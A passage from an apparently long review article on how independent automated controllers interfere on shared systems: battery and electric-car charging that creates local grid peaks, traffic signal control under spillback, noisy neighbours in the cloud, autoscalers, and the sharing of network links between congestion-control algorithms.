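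This is a sensible account of how a mature market should work, but it may not describe the present one. Hirth's second study, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026), mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet anticipate how electric cars respond to prices.

Correct predictions may not prevent new peaks if the batteries are identical. In equilibrium, power costs the same in several hours, so a program saves nothing by choosing one of them over another. If 2 a.m. becomes slightly cheaper than 3 a.m., every program picks 2 a.m. Retailers who expect this buy more power for 2 a.m., which makes that hour more expensive than 3 a.m., and the programs all move to 3 a.m. The fleet can keep switching between the two hours, as clients switch between servers when they all follow the same monitor.

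Hirth describes this oscillation, but his main simulation omits it because it calculates the equilibrium directly and assumes that households follow it. In an additional test, households choose at random among their equally cheap schedules, and the peak is still 4 per cent below the original. The test sets the probabilities so that the fleet's expected charging matches the equilibrium, and each household chooses independently. It therefore shows that random differences do little harm, but it does not cover thousands of copies of one program all choosing the same one of several equally cheap schedules.

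Differences between batteries would help avoid new peaks, and so would contracts that let the retailer control the batteries directly. The retailer could then spread charging across equally cheap hours without relying on the price.

### Why a single street can still be overloaded

The wholesale price reflects scarcity across a whole country or pricing zone, but not the limit of a street's transformer. On the December night, 50 batteries charging at full power would add 200 kilowatts to one local grid. By the price formula, that would raise the national price by about a tenth of a cent per megawatt-hour, too little to affect any program's charging decisions. The price rises enough to protect a street's transformer only because batteries on all the other streets are charging at the same time.

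Hirth tests this by putting the batteries on fewer local grids. When half as many grids have batteries, still with 50 on each, the peak is 4 per cent above the original instead of 6 per cent below. With a quarter as many grids, it is 24 per cent above. When only one grid has batteries, the result is the same as with fixed prices. A wealthy suburb that buys batteries long before the rest of the country could therefore have a new peak even if the market works perfectly.

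Hirth's third study, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), gives formulas for both cases. With fixed prices, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour:

new peak = other demand in that hour + number of batteries × power of each

In the German example, this is 78 + 50 × 4 = 278 kilowatts, well above the old peak of 169.

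If prices respond, the fleet fills the dip in net load. Suppose that net load falls and then rises by r gigawatts per hour, so the dip is V-shaped. Filling it to a depth of D gigawatts takes a triangle of energy that is D high and 2D/r hours wide, with an area of D²/r. If the fleet charges E gigawatt-hours in total, then D = √(rE). A street that has a share s of the fleet draws the same share of the charging:

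new peak = other demand when net load is lowest + s × √(rE)

On the December night, r is 3.9 and E is 76, so D is about 17 gigawatts. Split equally 190,000 ways, that is 91 kilowatts each. Adding 68 kilowatts of other demand gives 159 kilowatts, just below the old peak. The simulation gives 163 kilowatts for the same night.

The second formula does not include the batteries' maximum power, because they charge for longer than they would need to at full power. Doubling that power without changing their capacity has almost no effect on the simulated import peak when prices respond, but with fixed prices the increase in the peak goes from 83 to 214 per cent. The slope of the price curve is not in the formula either, since the formula holds as long as the price rises with net load.

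The formula and the simulation agree closely, but both assume the same equilibrium, so their agreement does not independently confirm the theory. Neither tests whether retailers and households would reach that equilibrium.

### Electric cars

Cars are a harder case because a typical German home charger draws 11 kilowatts and a car's battery is several times as large as a home battery. Of the 38 simulations of electric cars that Hirth reviewed, 34 leave out how charging affects prices.

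In his own model, half of the households have a car that charges when power is cheap and can also sell power back. The import peak rises by 260 per cent with fixed prices and by 5 per cent with prices that respond. The export peak rises by 115 per cent with fixed prices and falls by 6 per cent with prices that respond. These figures leave out the growth proportional to the 18 per cent more electricity that the households use. Without this adjustment, the import peak rises by about a quarter even when prices respond, and a transformer has to carry the unadjusted load.

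Clustering also matters more for cars. Concentrating the cars on a quarter as many local grids raises the adjusted import peak by about three quarters.

Hirth notes that the four earlier studies that let prices respond all found lower peaks than fixed-price studies with a similar share of electric cars. In two of them, however, the problem does not reliably disappear. Verzijlbergh and colleagues (2014) simulated 500 Dutch cars and found that, in a system with a lot of wind power, price-driven charging raised the peak on a local cable by 47 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for uncontrolled charging. With little wind, it created no new peak. Lilienkamp and colleagues (2025) found that fixed prices overstate the national peak in car charging by 75 per cent, but that even with prices that respond, up to 7.8 gigawatts of charging had to move to other hours to keep German transformers within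 their limits.

### Which tariff the household has

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different tariffs alike. A tariff with fixed cheap hours does not change on a given night, however many batteries charge. The retailer could move the cheap hours in next year's contract, but the batteries would then all charge in the new hours. Hirth treats such tariffs like fixed prices in his analytical model, and reports that in another of his simulations they produced the same peak as fixed prices.

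This limits his criticism of the earlier literature. Seven of the 18 battery simulations tested only tariffs or network charges set in advance, for which fixed prices are a reasonable assumption. His objection applies to the studies of hourly wholesale prices, especially those in which batteries are common nationwide.

The British trial cannot settle the dispute either. Its tariff also had fixed cheap hours, so both sides would expect the trial's 2 a.m. peak.

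Field evidence on hourly prices is mixed. Ovaere and Vergouwen (2026) followed about 42,000 Belgian households, some of which switched to them. The switch raised a household's monthly peak by only 76 watts and had no significant effect on groups of 25 households. But these households also paid a fee based on their own peak demand, which discourages charging at full power. In Denmark, Brylle and colleagues (2026) measured a residential substation with many electric cars and several industrial sites, and found that 76 per cent of overloads occurred at night, when other demand and prices were low.

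### Random delays, local charges and limits

The simplest remedy is to make devices start at different times. Jones and colleagues (2022) simulated electric cars on ten American local grids under a tariff that became cheaper at 7 p.m. When all the cars started charging immediately, the peak on residential grids rose by 20 per cent. When they started at random times, it fell by 5 per cent.

To lower the peak, a random delay before charging has to be long compared with the time a car takes to charge. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, as first made, required new home chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. This softens the jump in demand, which helps keep the grid's frequency steady. But it barely lowers the load on a transformer, because if 50 cars each need two hours and start within ten minutes of one another, all 50 still charge together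 for at least an hour and fifty minutes.

Local network charges can make households pay for using a busy grid, but charges set by time of day tend to create a new cheap hour. Van Montfoort and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 600 Dutch households with car chargers. In one version, households paid extra for using more than 5 kilowatts between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. They moved their charging to after 2 a.m., and in groups of ten households the new overloads outweighed the evening relief.

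Fees based on how much power a household draws at once can limit peaks better, because they reward slower charging at any hour. Lundblad and colleagues (2026) simulated Swedish grids where every car is electric. When cars charged in the cheapest hours, the average local peak rose by 73 per cent. It rose by only 10 per cent when households also paid a fee based on their highest power use each month. However, households pay this fee even when the transformer has plenty of spare capacity, so they may pass up cheap power without benefiting anyone.

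A network charge can also depend on the load on the transformer. In a field experiment at public charging stations in Utrecht, Brinkel and colleagues (2023) combined wholesale prices with a network charge that had three levels, depending on this load. They also limited how much cars could charge at the lowest levels, to avoid a delayed peak. Congestion occurred 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent under uncontrolled charging.

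A local price can itself cause problems if devices all respond to it at once. Nazir and Hiskens (2017) simulated 1,000 thermostats in a local market whose price keeps demand within the grid's limit. The thermostats still synchronised, and their combined load oscillated. Flath and Gottwalt (2016) kept simulated cars from all charging at the same time by updating the local price after each car chose its schedule, so that the next car's price reflected that choice.

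The most direct remedy is a limit set by the grid operator. On the street with six batteries, the transformer has 20 kilowatts to spare at night, so each battery may charge at up to 3.3 kilowatts. Charging then takes 2.4 hours instead of 2, which costs each household about 1.3 cents a day. In the Alberta trial, a second group let a manager schedule their charging, which halved the number of times the imaginary transformers exceeded their capacity.

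Limits require the operator to measure or estimate the load on each transformer, and a permanent limit keeps batteries from storing some cheap power. Hirth sees a case for operator limits or congestion-based network charges in local clusters, but thinks his results weaken the case for applying new measures everywhere. That distinction is reasonable for hourly wholesale prices, but under tariffs with fixed cheap hours, the grid needs some protection even where batteries are evenly spread.

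### Learned controllers

There is little evidence on whether controllers that learn would do better or worse. The closest large field trial involved Intelligent Octopus Go, a British tariff that its researchers describe as AI-managed. According to Transport and Energy, a trade publication, the program controls car charging based on wholesale prices and other electricity markets, while aiming to reach each driver's preferred battery level by their departure time.

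In this trial of 13,233 participants, Metcalfe and colleagues (2026) found that household demand in peak hours fell by 42 per cent. They did not measure the effect on local grids, and demand could fall in the evening but still reach a new peak at night. The program is labelled "AI", but it may not have learned from its own results, since software can follow prices closely by forecasting and optimising.

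In a simulation by Qu and colleagues (2026), a company that manages 1,000 cars used reinforcement learning to set hourly prices, rather than to schedule the cars, with the aim of maximising its own profit. When 30 per cent of the cars responded to these prices, the night peak was 25 per cent below the evening peak of uncontrolled charging. When half of them responded, the night peak was 25 per cent above that evening peak, or 55 per cent above it if the cars could also sell power back.

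## Can a traffic signal that clears its own queue slow the whole network?

Waiting cars take up space, so a queue can grow until it blocks the junction upstream. This is called spillback, and it can stop drivers who never meant to use the overfull road.

A signal phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as both directions of a main street. During the green, a queue drains at the saturation flow, which is about 1,800 cars an hour per lane, or one every two seconds. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, put the time lost in each change of phase at 3 to 8 seconds. They also note that disturbances in a traffic jam travel backwards at about 15 kilometres an hour, so a driver 300 metres back in the queue waits more than a minute after the light turns green before moving.

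### Releasing cars into a full road

Suppose a main street runs through two junctions, first West and then East. The road between them is 300 metres long, with one lane that can hold 40 cars. It contains 35, all waiting at East's light. That light has just turned green and will stay green for 40 seconds, but the last car in line won't move for about 63 seconds. Until then, the road has room for only five more cars.

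At West, 20 cars are waiting to enter this road. Three more are waiting on a cross street that leads to an empty road. Another car joins the cross-street queue after 5 seconds, and then one every 10 seconds. West's controller has to choose which street gets the next 20 seconds of green. If it chooses the main street, five cars fill the road and two more stop in the middle of the junction.

| Measured at West over 20 seconds | Green for main street | Green for cross street |
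|---|---|---|
| Cars still waiting at the end | 18 | 20 |
| Cars that have passed the stop line | 7 | 5 |
| Total waiting time | 396 s | 415 s |

The main street is the better choice by all three measures, but the two cars remain in the junction until the line ahead of them moves. West now gives the cross street a green light, but nobody can get through. After one minute, nine cars are waiting there and their drivers have lost a total of six minutes. With a green light for the whole minute, they would have lost about 15 seconds.

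The drivers on the main street gain nothing in return. Only 20 of the 35 cars waiting at East get through during this green, so the cars from West just wait in a different place. If the two drivers had kept the junction clear, the main street would have wasted only 10 seconds of green.

### What local rewards leave out

Queue length, throughput and delay are also common rewards for learned traffic signals. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, gave a justification for using queue length at a single junction:

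average travel time = (duration × average queue) ÷ number of cars + driving time without stops

For example, if a queue averages 10 cars over 600 seconds and 200 cars pass through in that time, each car waits an average of 30 seconds. At a single signal, a shorter queue therefore means a shorter journey. In a network, a car that leaves one queue may join the next, so West's queue can shrink without anyone arriving earlier.

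A learned controller that gives enough weight to later rewards could account for part of the problem, because West's own cross-street queue eventually grows. But it would also need to measure how full the road ahead is. The controller that Zheng and colleagues designed receives only the number of cars on each approaching lane and the current phase, so it can't distinguish an empty exit road from a full one. If West's queues reach back to other junctions, West's reward doesn't count the drivers blocked there.

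### When local optimisation becomes unstable

Local optimisation can fail even if roads never fill up. Lämmer and Helbing designed a rule-based controller that predicts arrivals over a short period and gives green to the flow with the highest priority:

priority = cars expected to pass ÷ (changeover time + green time needed)

A flow that is not being served also has a penalty for switching back added to its denominator. This example leaves out that penalty and any new arrivals, and assumes that a changeover takes 5 seconds. Twenty cars on a two-lane main street need 20 seconds of green, which gives a priority of 20/25, or 0.8. Six cars on a one-lane side street need 12 seconds, which gives 6/17, or 0.35. However long the side-street queue becomes, its priority stays below 0.5, because one lane can release only one car every two seconds. The main street's priority exceeds 0.5 once it has more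 than five cars.

In a simulation of one junction with two main streets and two side streets, this rule produced shorter queues than a fixed 120-second cycle when traffic was light. Above about 60 per cent of capacity, it served the side streets too rarely and their queues kept growing. The fixed cycle can handle traffic up to 83 per cent of capacity.

Joining junctions can also make them unstable. Lämmer and Helbing simulated a rule that keeps a light green until its queue is empty. The rule is optimal and stable at a suitable single junction, but when they joined two such junctions with traffic in both directions, the queues grew without limit, for the same reason as in the Rybko-Stolyar network.

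Their remedy is a second rule that overrides the first. A flow goes onto a priority list when its expected number of cars exceeds

threshold = average arrival rate × T × (Tmax − z) ÷ (Tmax − T)

where z is the time between the end of its last green and the end of its next one, T is the desired interval and Tmax is the longest allowed. With 180 cars an hour, T = 120 seconds and Tmax = 180 seconds, the threshold is six cars at an interval of 120 seconds, three at 150 and zero at 180. Flows on the list get green in the order in which they joined it, until their queue is empty or they reach a maximum green time.

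This second rule alone produced longer queues than the fixed cycle, but the combination produced shorter ones at every traffic level. It also stabilised the two connected junctions and shortened queues in a simulated nine-by-nine network. The fixed-time signals in that network were fairly easy to beat, because their cycles started at random offsets and so had no planned green waves. The model also assumes that a full road never blocks the junction behind it, so the results don't show how the rule performs under spillback.

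### Counting the queue ahead

Max-pressure control takes the next road into account directly. Tassiulas and Ephremides developed the idea in 1992 to choose which links in a radio network should transmit. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how two teams adapted it to traffic about 20 years later.

The method follows from a measure of congestion that penalises long queues more than proportionally. Let x be the number of cars waiting upstream and y the number waiting downstream, and measure congestion by x² + y². If one car moves from the first queue to the second, the measure changes by

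(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2.

Congestion therefore falls most where the upstream queue exceeds the downstream queue by the most. If cars can take several roads after the next junction, y is the average of the queues for those roads, weighted by the share of cars that take each one. The pressure of a phase is

pressure = sum over its movements of saturation flow × (x − y)

and the controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

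In the two-junction example, the main street's pressure is 0.5 × (20 − 35) = −7.5 and the cross street's is 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5, so the cross street gets the green light and nobody blocks the junction. The only extra information West's controller needs is the length of the queue at East.

The squares are essential. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) also examine the plain sum of all queues in *Lyapunov Function based adaptive network signal control with deep reinforcement learning*. That sum doesn't change when a car moves from one queue to another. Treating each junction separately then leads to a rule that maximises each junction's own outflow. They call this rule myopic because it ignores effects on connected junctions.

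Max-pressure also has a strong theoretical guarantee. If any signal plan can keep the average queues in a network bounded, max-pressure can do so too, without knowing the demand in advance. (The proof excludes demand exactly at the limit of capacity.) It shows that the expected change in the sum of squared queues at each step is at most

k − ε × (size of the queues)

where k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues are larger than k/ε, the sum tends to fall. This keeps the long-run average bounded, but the bound can be very large when there is little spare capacity.

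Al Asif and colleagues list the main assumptions of the original method:

- Roads can hold an unlimited number of cars.
- A car that leaves one queue joins the next one immediately.
- Each turning movement has its own queue.
- The share of cars making each turn is known on average and does not depend on the signals.

*Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) explicitly assumes infinite queue capacity, and so does the proof for a later variant in *C-MP* (2024). *C-MP* correctly notes that its controller can operate without this assumption, but the guarantee then no longer follows from the proof.

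Drivers on quiet streets can also face long waits even when average queues are bounded, because a side street with two cars may go a long time without having the highest pressure. Robbennolt and colleagues (2022) therefore set a maximum interval between green lights for each phase, which reduced the longest delays in their simulations.

### What happens when roads fill up

*Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) shows that the original back-pressure method can waste green time and spread congestion when road space is limited. For example, if a short road is full with 10 cars and 30 more are waiting to enter it, the difference between the two queues is 20. A cross street with 8 cars waiting and an empty road ahead has a difference of only 8, so the controller gives green to the 30 cars, which cannot move.

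One correction is to divide each queue by the capacity of its road. If the 30 cars are on a road that holds 60, the difference becomes 30/60 − 10/10 = −0.5. The cross street, with eight cars on a road that holds 40, has a difference of 0.2, so it gets the green light. But this correction makes each car on a short road count for more even when traffic is light, which can give small roads unnecessarily long greens. Gregoire and colleagues instead use a curve that treats nearly empty roads alike and rises more steeply as a road fills.

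Li and Jabari (2019) restored the stability guarantee for a version in which roads inside the network have limited space. Their proof still allows unlimited queues on the roads leading into the network, although in a real city those roads have junctions too.

*CityLight* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) clearly shows the difference road length makes. It tests signals on five simulated networks during one morning rush hour. The table shows how many trips drivers completed.

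| Network and number of junctions | Fixed times | Max-pressure | Max-pressure adjusted for road length | CityLight (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 196 | 2,343 | 2,731 | 3,371 | 3,962 |
| Chaoyang in Beijing, 97 | 6,076 | 1,215 | 5,909 | 7,702 |
| Central Beijing, 885 | 18,602 | 5,448 | 18,950 | 21,548 |
| Jinan, about 4,000 | 33,681 | 2,492 | 33,367 | 36,742 |
| Beijing, 13,952 | 60,615 | 15,563 | 64,613 | 70,451 |

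Plain max-pressure did far worse than fixed signal times everywhere except on Manhattan's regular grid. Zeng and colleagues explain that long roads hold more cars and so keep getting green lights, while cars on other roads are trapped. Dividing the number of cars by the length of the road removed most of the loss, which supports this explanation.

These failures do not always occur. *LightSim* (2026) compared five controllers on six simulated city networks with 40 to 131 signals, and max-pressure came first in four. The two studies use different simulators, networks and traffic, so it is unclear which difference matters most to the results.

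### Learned controllers and their neighbours

*Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) notes that training can become unstable when each learned controller sees only its own junction while its neighbours are learning too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists an earlier simulation in which controllers that took account of their neighbours outperformed two independent methods.

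Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied spillback in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated two junctions 300 metres apart, where controllers could lengthen, shorten or keep the current green time. The reward was negative and fell further as cars waited longer. They varied the traffic so that the spillback rate, their measure of how often spillback occurred in a training run, was 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

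Their method uses one neural network for both junctions, with some parameters that concern a single junction and others that connect the two. According to the published algorithm, training adjusts all the parameters when spillback occurs and only the single-junction ones otherwise. At a spillback rate of 0.5, the reward after 600 training runs was about −18,000, compared with −21,000 and −22,000 for two methods that trained each junction independently. At a rate of 0.3, it was about −17,000 after 400 runs, against −18,000 for controllers that exchanged their measurements, actions and rewards.

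This is direct but limited evidence that joint learning can help under spillback. The figures are single points on fluctuating training curves. The new method also did better when there was no spillback, so its advantage cannot come entirely from handling blocked roads. Elsewhere, the paper reverses the rule for which parameters to adjust, so it is hard to know exactly what the researchers tested.

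The paper also offers a proof that independent learning is as good as central learning when there is no spillback. The proof assumes that, without spillback, neither junction affects the other. But cars released by one junction still arrive at the next, and the timing of their release determines whether they meet a red light.

CityLight is designed for much larger networks. All junctions use the same learned policy, which takes in measurements from neighbouring junctions. Each junction's reward also includes the average reward of its immediate neighbours:

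combined reward = own reward + 0.2 × average of neighbours' rewards

The original reward falls as queues get longer. When Zeng and colleagues removed the neighbours' rewards, throughput fell by 1.28 per cent. Removing any one of three components that process the neighbours' measurements reduced throughput by 1.66 to 2.23 per cent. Information about neighbours therefore seems to have mattered somewhat more than a share in their rewards. The antenna experiment by Mendo and colleagues could not separate these two effects.

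The effect may be small partly because the weight on neighbours' queues is small. The researchers chose it from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the two-junction example, the road to East contains 30 cars after 20 seconds if West releases the main street, and 25 if it does not. With East as the only neighbour and a weight of 0.2, West's combined reward is −18 − 0.2 × 30 = −24 for the main street and −20 − 0.2 × 25 = −25 for the cross street. Based on those 20 seconds alone, West would still release the main street and block the junction. It would switch to the cross street only if the weight exceeded 0.4. If four neighbours shared the 0.2 weight, each one's queue would count for only a twentieth as much as West's own.

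The same study includes two older learned methods that give every junction its own neural network. CoLight uses information from neighbouring junctions, while FRAP does not. Vehicles completed about 8 per cent more trips under CoLight than under FRAP in Chaoyang and central Beijing, and 78 per cent more in Manhattan. The methods differ in other ways too, so these gaps do not measure the value of coordination alone.

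Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more realistic test of a single street. They simulated seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta, using traffic counts and drone video to match real conditions. Each controller's reward depends only on the delay at its own junction. During training, a second neural network estimates the expected reward from the state of the whole street, but in operation each controller sees only its own approaches and signals.

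Compared with the timing plans used on the real street, the learned controllers cut travel time by 2 per cent in the direction that those plans favour and by 24 per cent in the other. Delay also fell for all the cross-street through traffic that the researchers measured, so the gains on the main street did not come at the expense of those drivers. The researchers did not evaluate junctions beyond the seven or report results for buses or pedestrians. They tested at most 5 per cent more traffic than they had counted, because some junctions were already close to capacity. They also did not compare the controllers with independently trained ones, so the study does not establish how much the shared training helped.

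### Evidence from real streets

Many cities already use adaptive signals, but most do not use learned controllers. Established systems such as SCOOT and SCATS collect data from across a network and adjust coordinated timing plans centrally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) says learned control still faces several obstacles before it is ready for use on real roads, including simplified signal plans and too little testing under changing demand. Its controller reduced delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, but it was tested at only one simulated junction, so the results could not show effects on neighbouring junctions.

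Al Asif and colleagues describe two field trials of rule-based controllers related to max-pressure. Mercader and colleagues (2020) used travel times instead of queue lengths, comparing those on the approaching road and the roads ahead. In their trial, travel time was 4 per cent lower than with optimised fixed timings. In their earlier simulations, however, there were fewer unstable runs but longer travel times.

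Dixit and colleagues (2020) tested a controller at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, using crowdsourced data on delays. It generally reduced delays on the approaches to the junctions compared with fixed timings. However, the controller does not account for congestion on the roads ahead, and measuring delay on the approaches can miss that congestion too. The trial could therefore show an improvement even if the signals merely moved some of the waiting to the next junction.

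The review's accounts of these trials give no separate results for side streets, buses, pedestrians or neighbouring junctions. Leaving these out can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour save 10 seconds each on a main road, while 300 drivers on side streets lose 40 seconds each. An evaluation of the main road alone would show 10,000 seconds saved, even though drivers overall lose 2,000.

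Counting vehicles instead of people can also be misleading. A 30-second delay to a bus with 40 passengers adds up to 20 minutes of passenger time, but a controller that counts vehicles treats it the same as a 30-second delay to one car. In a variant called Transit-MP, passengers count towards a bus's priority on the approaching road but not on the road ahead, where a full bus takes up no more space than an empty one. Vehicle queues also leave out pedestrians, so a controller judged only on those queues gains nothing by giving pedestrians more crossing time than its fixed safety settings require.

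## How do automated services harm each other on shared computers and networks?

Cloud companies rent parts of the same computers to many customers, called tenants. A tenant's programs usually run in virtual machines or containers, which limit how much processor time and memory they can use. But programs on one server also share resources that these limits do not cover: the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), the path to main memory, the disks and the network connection. Beyond the server, tenants compete for network links and the provider's spare machines.

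Two common kinds of controller manage these resources. An autoscaler adds machines to a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. A congestion controller is software on each sending computer that sets how fast that computer sends data. Each normally measures only its own service or connection.

### A noisy neighbour on one server

A noisy neighbour is a tenant whose work slows down others on the same hardware. *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments* (Schiavo, Milanezi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a testbed where one server ran five tenants' containers. Four tenants, the victims, ran constant artificial workloads that mainly used the processor, memory, disk or network. The fifth ran heavier workloads of the same kinds, following a fixed script rather than learning.

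The researchers ran ten rounds, each with seven phases of 1,000 seconds. The noisy tenant was idle in the first phase, loaded the processor, memory, network and disk in turn over the next four, loaded all of them at once in the sixth, and was idle again in the last. The table shows how the victims fared in the sixth phase.

| Victim | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Disk traffic | −67.6% |
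| Memory | Processor use | −56.4% |
| Processor | Processor use | −56.4% |
| Network | Network throughput | −6.7%, with large differences between rounds |

The harm often crossed from one resource to another. The disk victim lost 35 to 37 per cent of its traffic even when the noisy tenant loaded only the processor, memory or network. The processor victim lost slightly more during the network load (36.3 per cent) than during the processor load (32.6 per cent), perhaps because heavy network traffic keeps interrupting the processor. An operator who looks only for another heavy user of the same resource could therefore miss the noisy tenant.

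These losses occurred even though all the tenants had quotas. But the test was deliberately severe. Each of the noisy tenant's containers could use four times as much processor time and memory as a victim's, and the researchers put all the tenants on one server to make interference easy to observe. The results show how bad interference can get, but not how often it gets that bad in a commercial cloud.

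### Can statistics identify the culprit?

Schiavo and colleagues also tested for Granger causality, which asks whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. The test fits the model

victim's next value = weighted sum of its own past values + weighted sum of the neighbour's past values + error

and checks whether the second sum makes the prediction significantly better. If it does, the test counts a causal link from the neighbour to the victim.

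There were about 20 links among the tenants when the noisy tenant was idle. The number rose to 25 under the processor load, 30 under the memory load, 31 under the network and disk loads, and 35 under all of them together, an increase of 75 per cent. The noisy tenant was the source of 12 to 15 of those 35 links.

The 20 initial links should be treated with caution, because the four victims were supposed to be independent. With four measures for each of four tenants, there are 192 possible tests between different tenants. If the researchers ran them all at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about ten links. Chance does not explain most of the later links, since 28 of the 35 recurred in at least eight of the ten rounds. The number of links also does not measure damage. The network and disk loads produced the same number of links, although the disk victim lost almost twice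 as much traffic under the disk load.

The paper treats its Granger results as proof of causation, which goes too far. If a background task on the server slowed one tenant and then, two seconds later, another, the first tenant's measurements would help to predict the second's even though the first tenant had no effect on the second. The experiment provides better evidence, because the victims slowed down when the researchers switched the noisy tenant on. However, the phases always came in the same order, so gradual changes in the server could account for some of the differences between them. A cloud operator cannot switch customers off at will, but could use a Granger test to narrow the list of suspects before a more direct check, such as briefly limiting one tenant's disk use.

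### Autoscalers with conflicting or misleading information

A simple reactive autoscaler aims for a certain level of processor use:

machines needed = machines running × measured use ÷ target use

If ten machines run at 90 per cent and the target is 60, the service needs 15. This rule responds only after demand has changed. A proactive autoscaler forecasts demand and acts in advance, but its forecasts can be wrong.

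Hybrid autoscalers both forecast demand and react to current load. Zou, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *OptScaler* that these two parts often work independently and can reach conflicting decisions. For example, the forecasting part may request eight machines for a quiet evening while the reactive part requests 15 to handle a sudden surge. Existing hybrids mostly use a preset rule to choose one of the two answers. OptScaler instead feeds a learned forecast and a continually updated estimate of processor use into a single model predictive controller, which decides how many machines to run. In the paper's tests, it reduced missed service targets by over 36 per cent compared with other autoscalers. The payment company Alipay uses OptScaler for its live services.

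A noisy neighbour could also cause an autoscaler to underestimate how many machines a service needs. Zou and colleagues show that average processor use at Alipay rises in proportion to the number of requests per machine, which makes it a reasonable measure of demand. But in the experiment by Schiavo and colleagues, the processor victim's use fell by 56 per cent while its workload stayed the same. Under the rule above, a service with ten machines at the 60 per cent target would appear to need only five after such a fall, even though it was already performing poorly. Neither study tested this combination, and an autoscaler that also monitors response times might detect the mistake.

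### How congestion controllers react to a full link

When senders put more data onto a network link than it can carry, the excess packets wait in a buffer, and when the buffer is full, the link drops packets. Each sender's congestion controller limits the data in flight, which is data sent but not yet confirmed by the receiver. No central scheduler divides the link among the connections, or flows.

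The right amount of data in flight for a single flow is the bandwidth-delay product, which is the link's capacity multiplied by the round-trip time on an empty route. At 100 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds, it is 4 megabits, or about 333 packets. The link is partly idle if the sender keeps less than this in flight, and any excess only makes the queue longer.

Cubic, the default controller in Linux, follows a fixed rule based on packet loss. It increases the data in flight until the buffer overflows, cuts back, and then increases it again. Google's BBR, introduced in 2016, is also rule-based, but it estimates the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time and tries to keep the data in flight at about the product of the two (the bandwidth-delay product).

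The first version, BBRv1, does not slow down when packets are lost. If it shares a small buffer with Cubic, both lose packets but only Cubic slows down, so BBRv1 gets more of the bandwidth. BBRv1 caps its data in flight at about two bandwidth-delay products. In a very large buffer, Cubic can keep more data than that in the queue and take the larger share.

Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested an earlier formula for the outcome on FABRIC, a large research network:

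combined share of the loss-based flows = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

where X is the buffer size in bandwidth-delay products, q is its size in packets and N is the number of BBRv1 flows. BBRv1 gets the rest, minus a little for the moments when it slows down to measure the round-trip time. On the 100-megabit link with X = 4 and one BBRv1 flow, the loss-based share is 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.003, or about 37 per cent.

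The formula does not include the number of loss-based flows, so BBRv1's predicted share stays the same however many there are. With one Cubic flow, the formula predicts 63 megabits per second for BBRv1 and 37 for Cubic. With nine, BBRv1 would still get about 63 and each Cubic flow about 4, although an equal split would give every flow 10. Sarpkaya and colleagues tested the formula with only one loss-based flow competing with BBRv1 and found a typical error of about seven percentage points.

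Google changed the design in later versions. BBRv2 reacts to packet loss, and in the same tests it got less than an equal share of bandwidth when competing with Cubic. BBRv3 got close to an equal share when buffers were small and less when they were large.

However, the result depends heavily on the route. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one Cubic flow against two BBRv3 flows on a 200-megabit link with a round-trip time of 160 milliseconds and a buffer of 0.75 bandwidth-delay products. Cubic averaged 22.68 megabits per second over the three-minute test, but only 4.16 once the flows had settled. An equal split would have given it about 67. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that on long routes, Cubic needs much longer to build its rate back up after a loss, and BBRv3 can take over the link in the meantime.

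Competition for processor time can also affect how senders share a network link. *2BRobust* (2026) tested a version of BBRv3 with a patch for virtual machines that have to wait for processor time. When the senders had only 25 to 50 per cent of a processor, Cubic took 60 to 75 per cent of the bandwidth because it copes better with these waits. A tenant that uses a lot of a server's processor time can therefore reduce another tenant's share of a network link without sending any data itself.

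### Learned congestion controllers

Learned controllers are attractive mainly because Cubic wastes capacity. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora, an early controller trained by reinforcement learning, used 93 per cent of a link whose capacity kept changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than Cubic. Aurora's reward rises with its own throughput and falls with delay and loss. But a test with a single flow cannot show how a controller affects other flows, a limitation that also applies when PACIFISTA profiles radio applications alone.

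In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran 6,270 flows on an emulated network. The table summarises results for three controllers trained by reinforcement learning and for BBRv3. Small buffers in the table are 0.2 bandwidth-delay products and large buffers are 4.

| Controller | Against a copy of itself | Against Cubic, small buffer | Against Cubic, large buffer |
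|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | Often unequal | Takes nearly everything | Often gets less than Cubic |
| Sage (learned) | Mostly equal | Usually takes more, but varies greatly | Gives up most of the link |
| Astraea (learned) | Equal within its training range | Fairly equal | Gives up most of the link |
| BBRv3 (rule-based) | Equal except in large buffers | Takes most of the link | Roughly equal on long routes |

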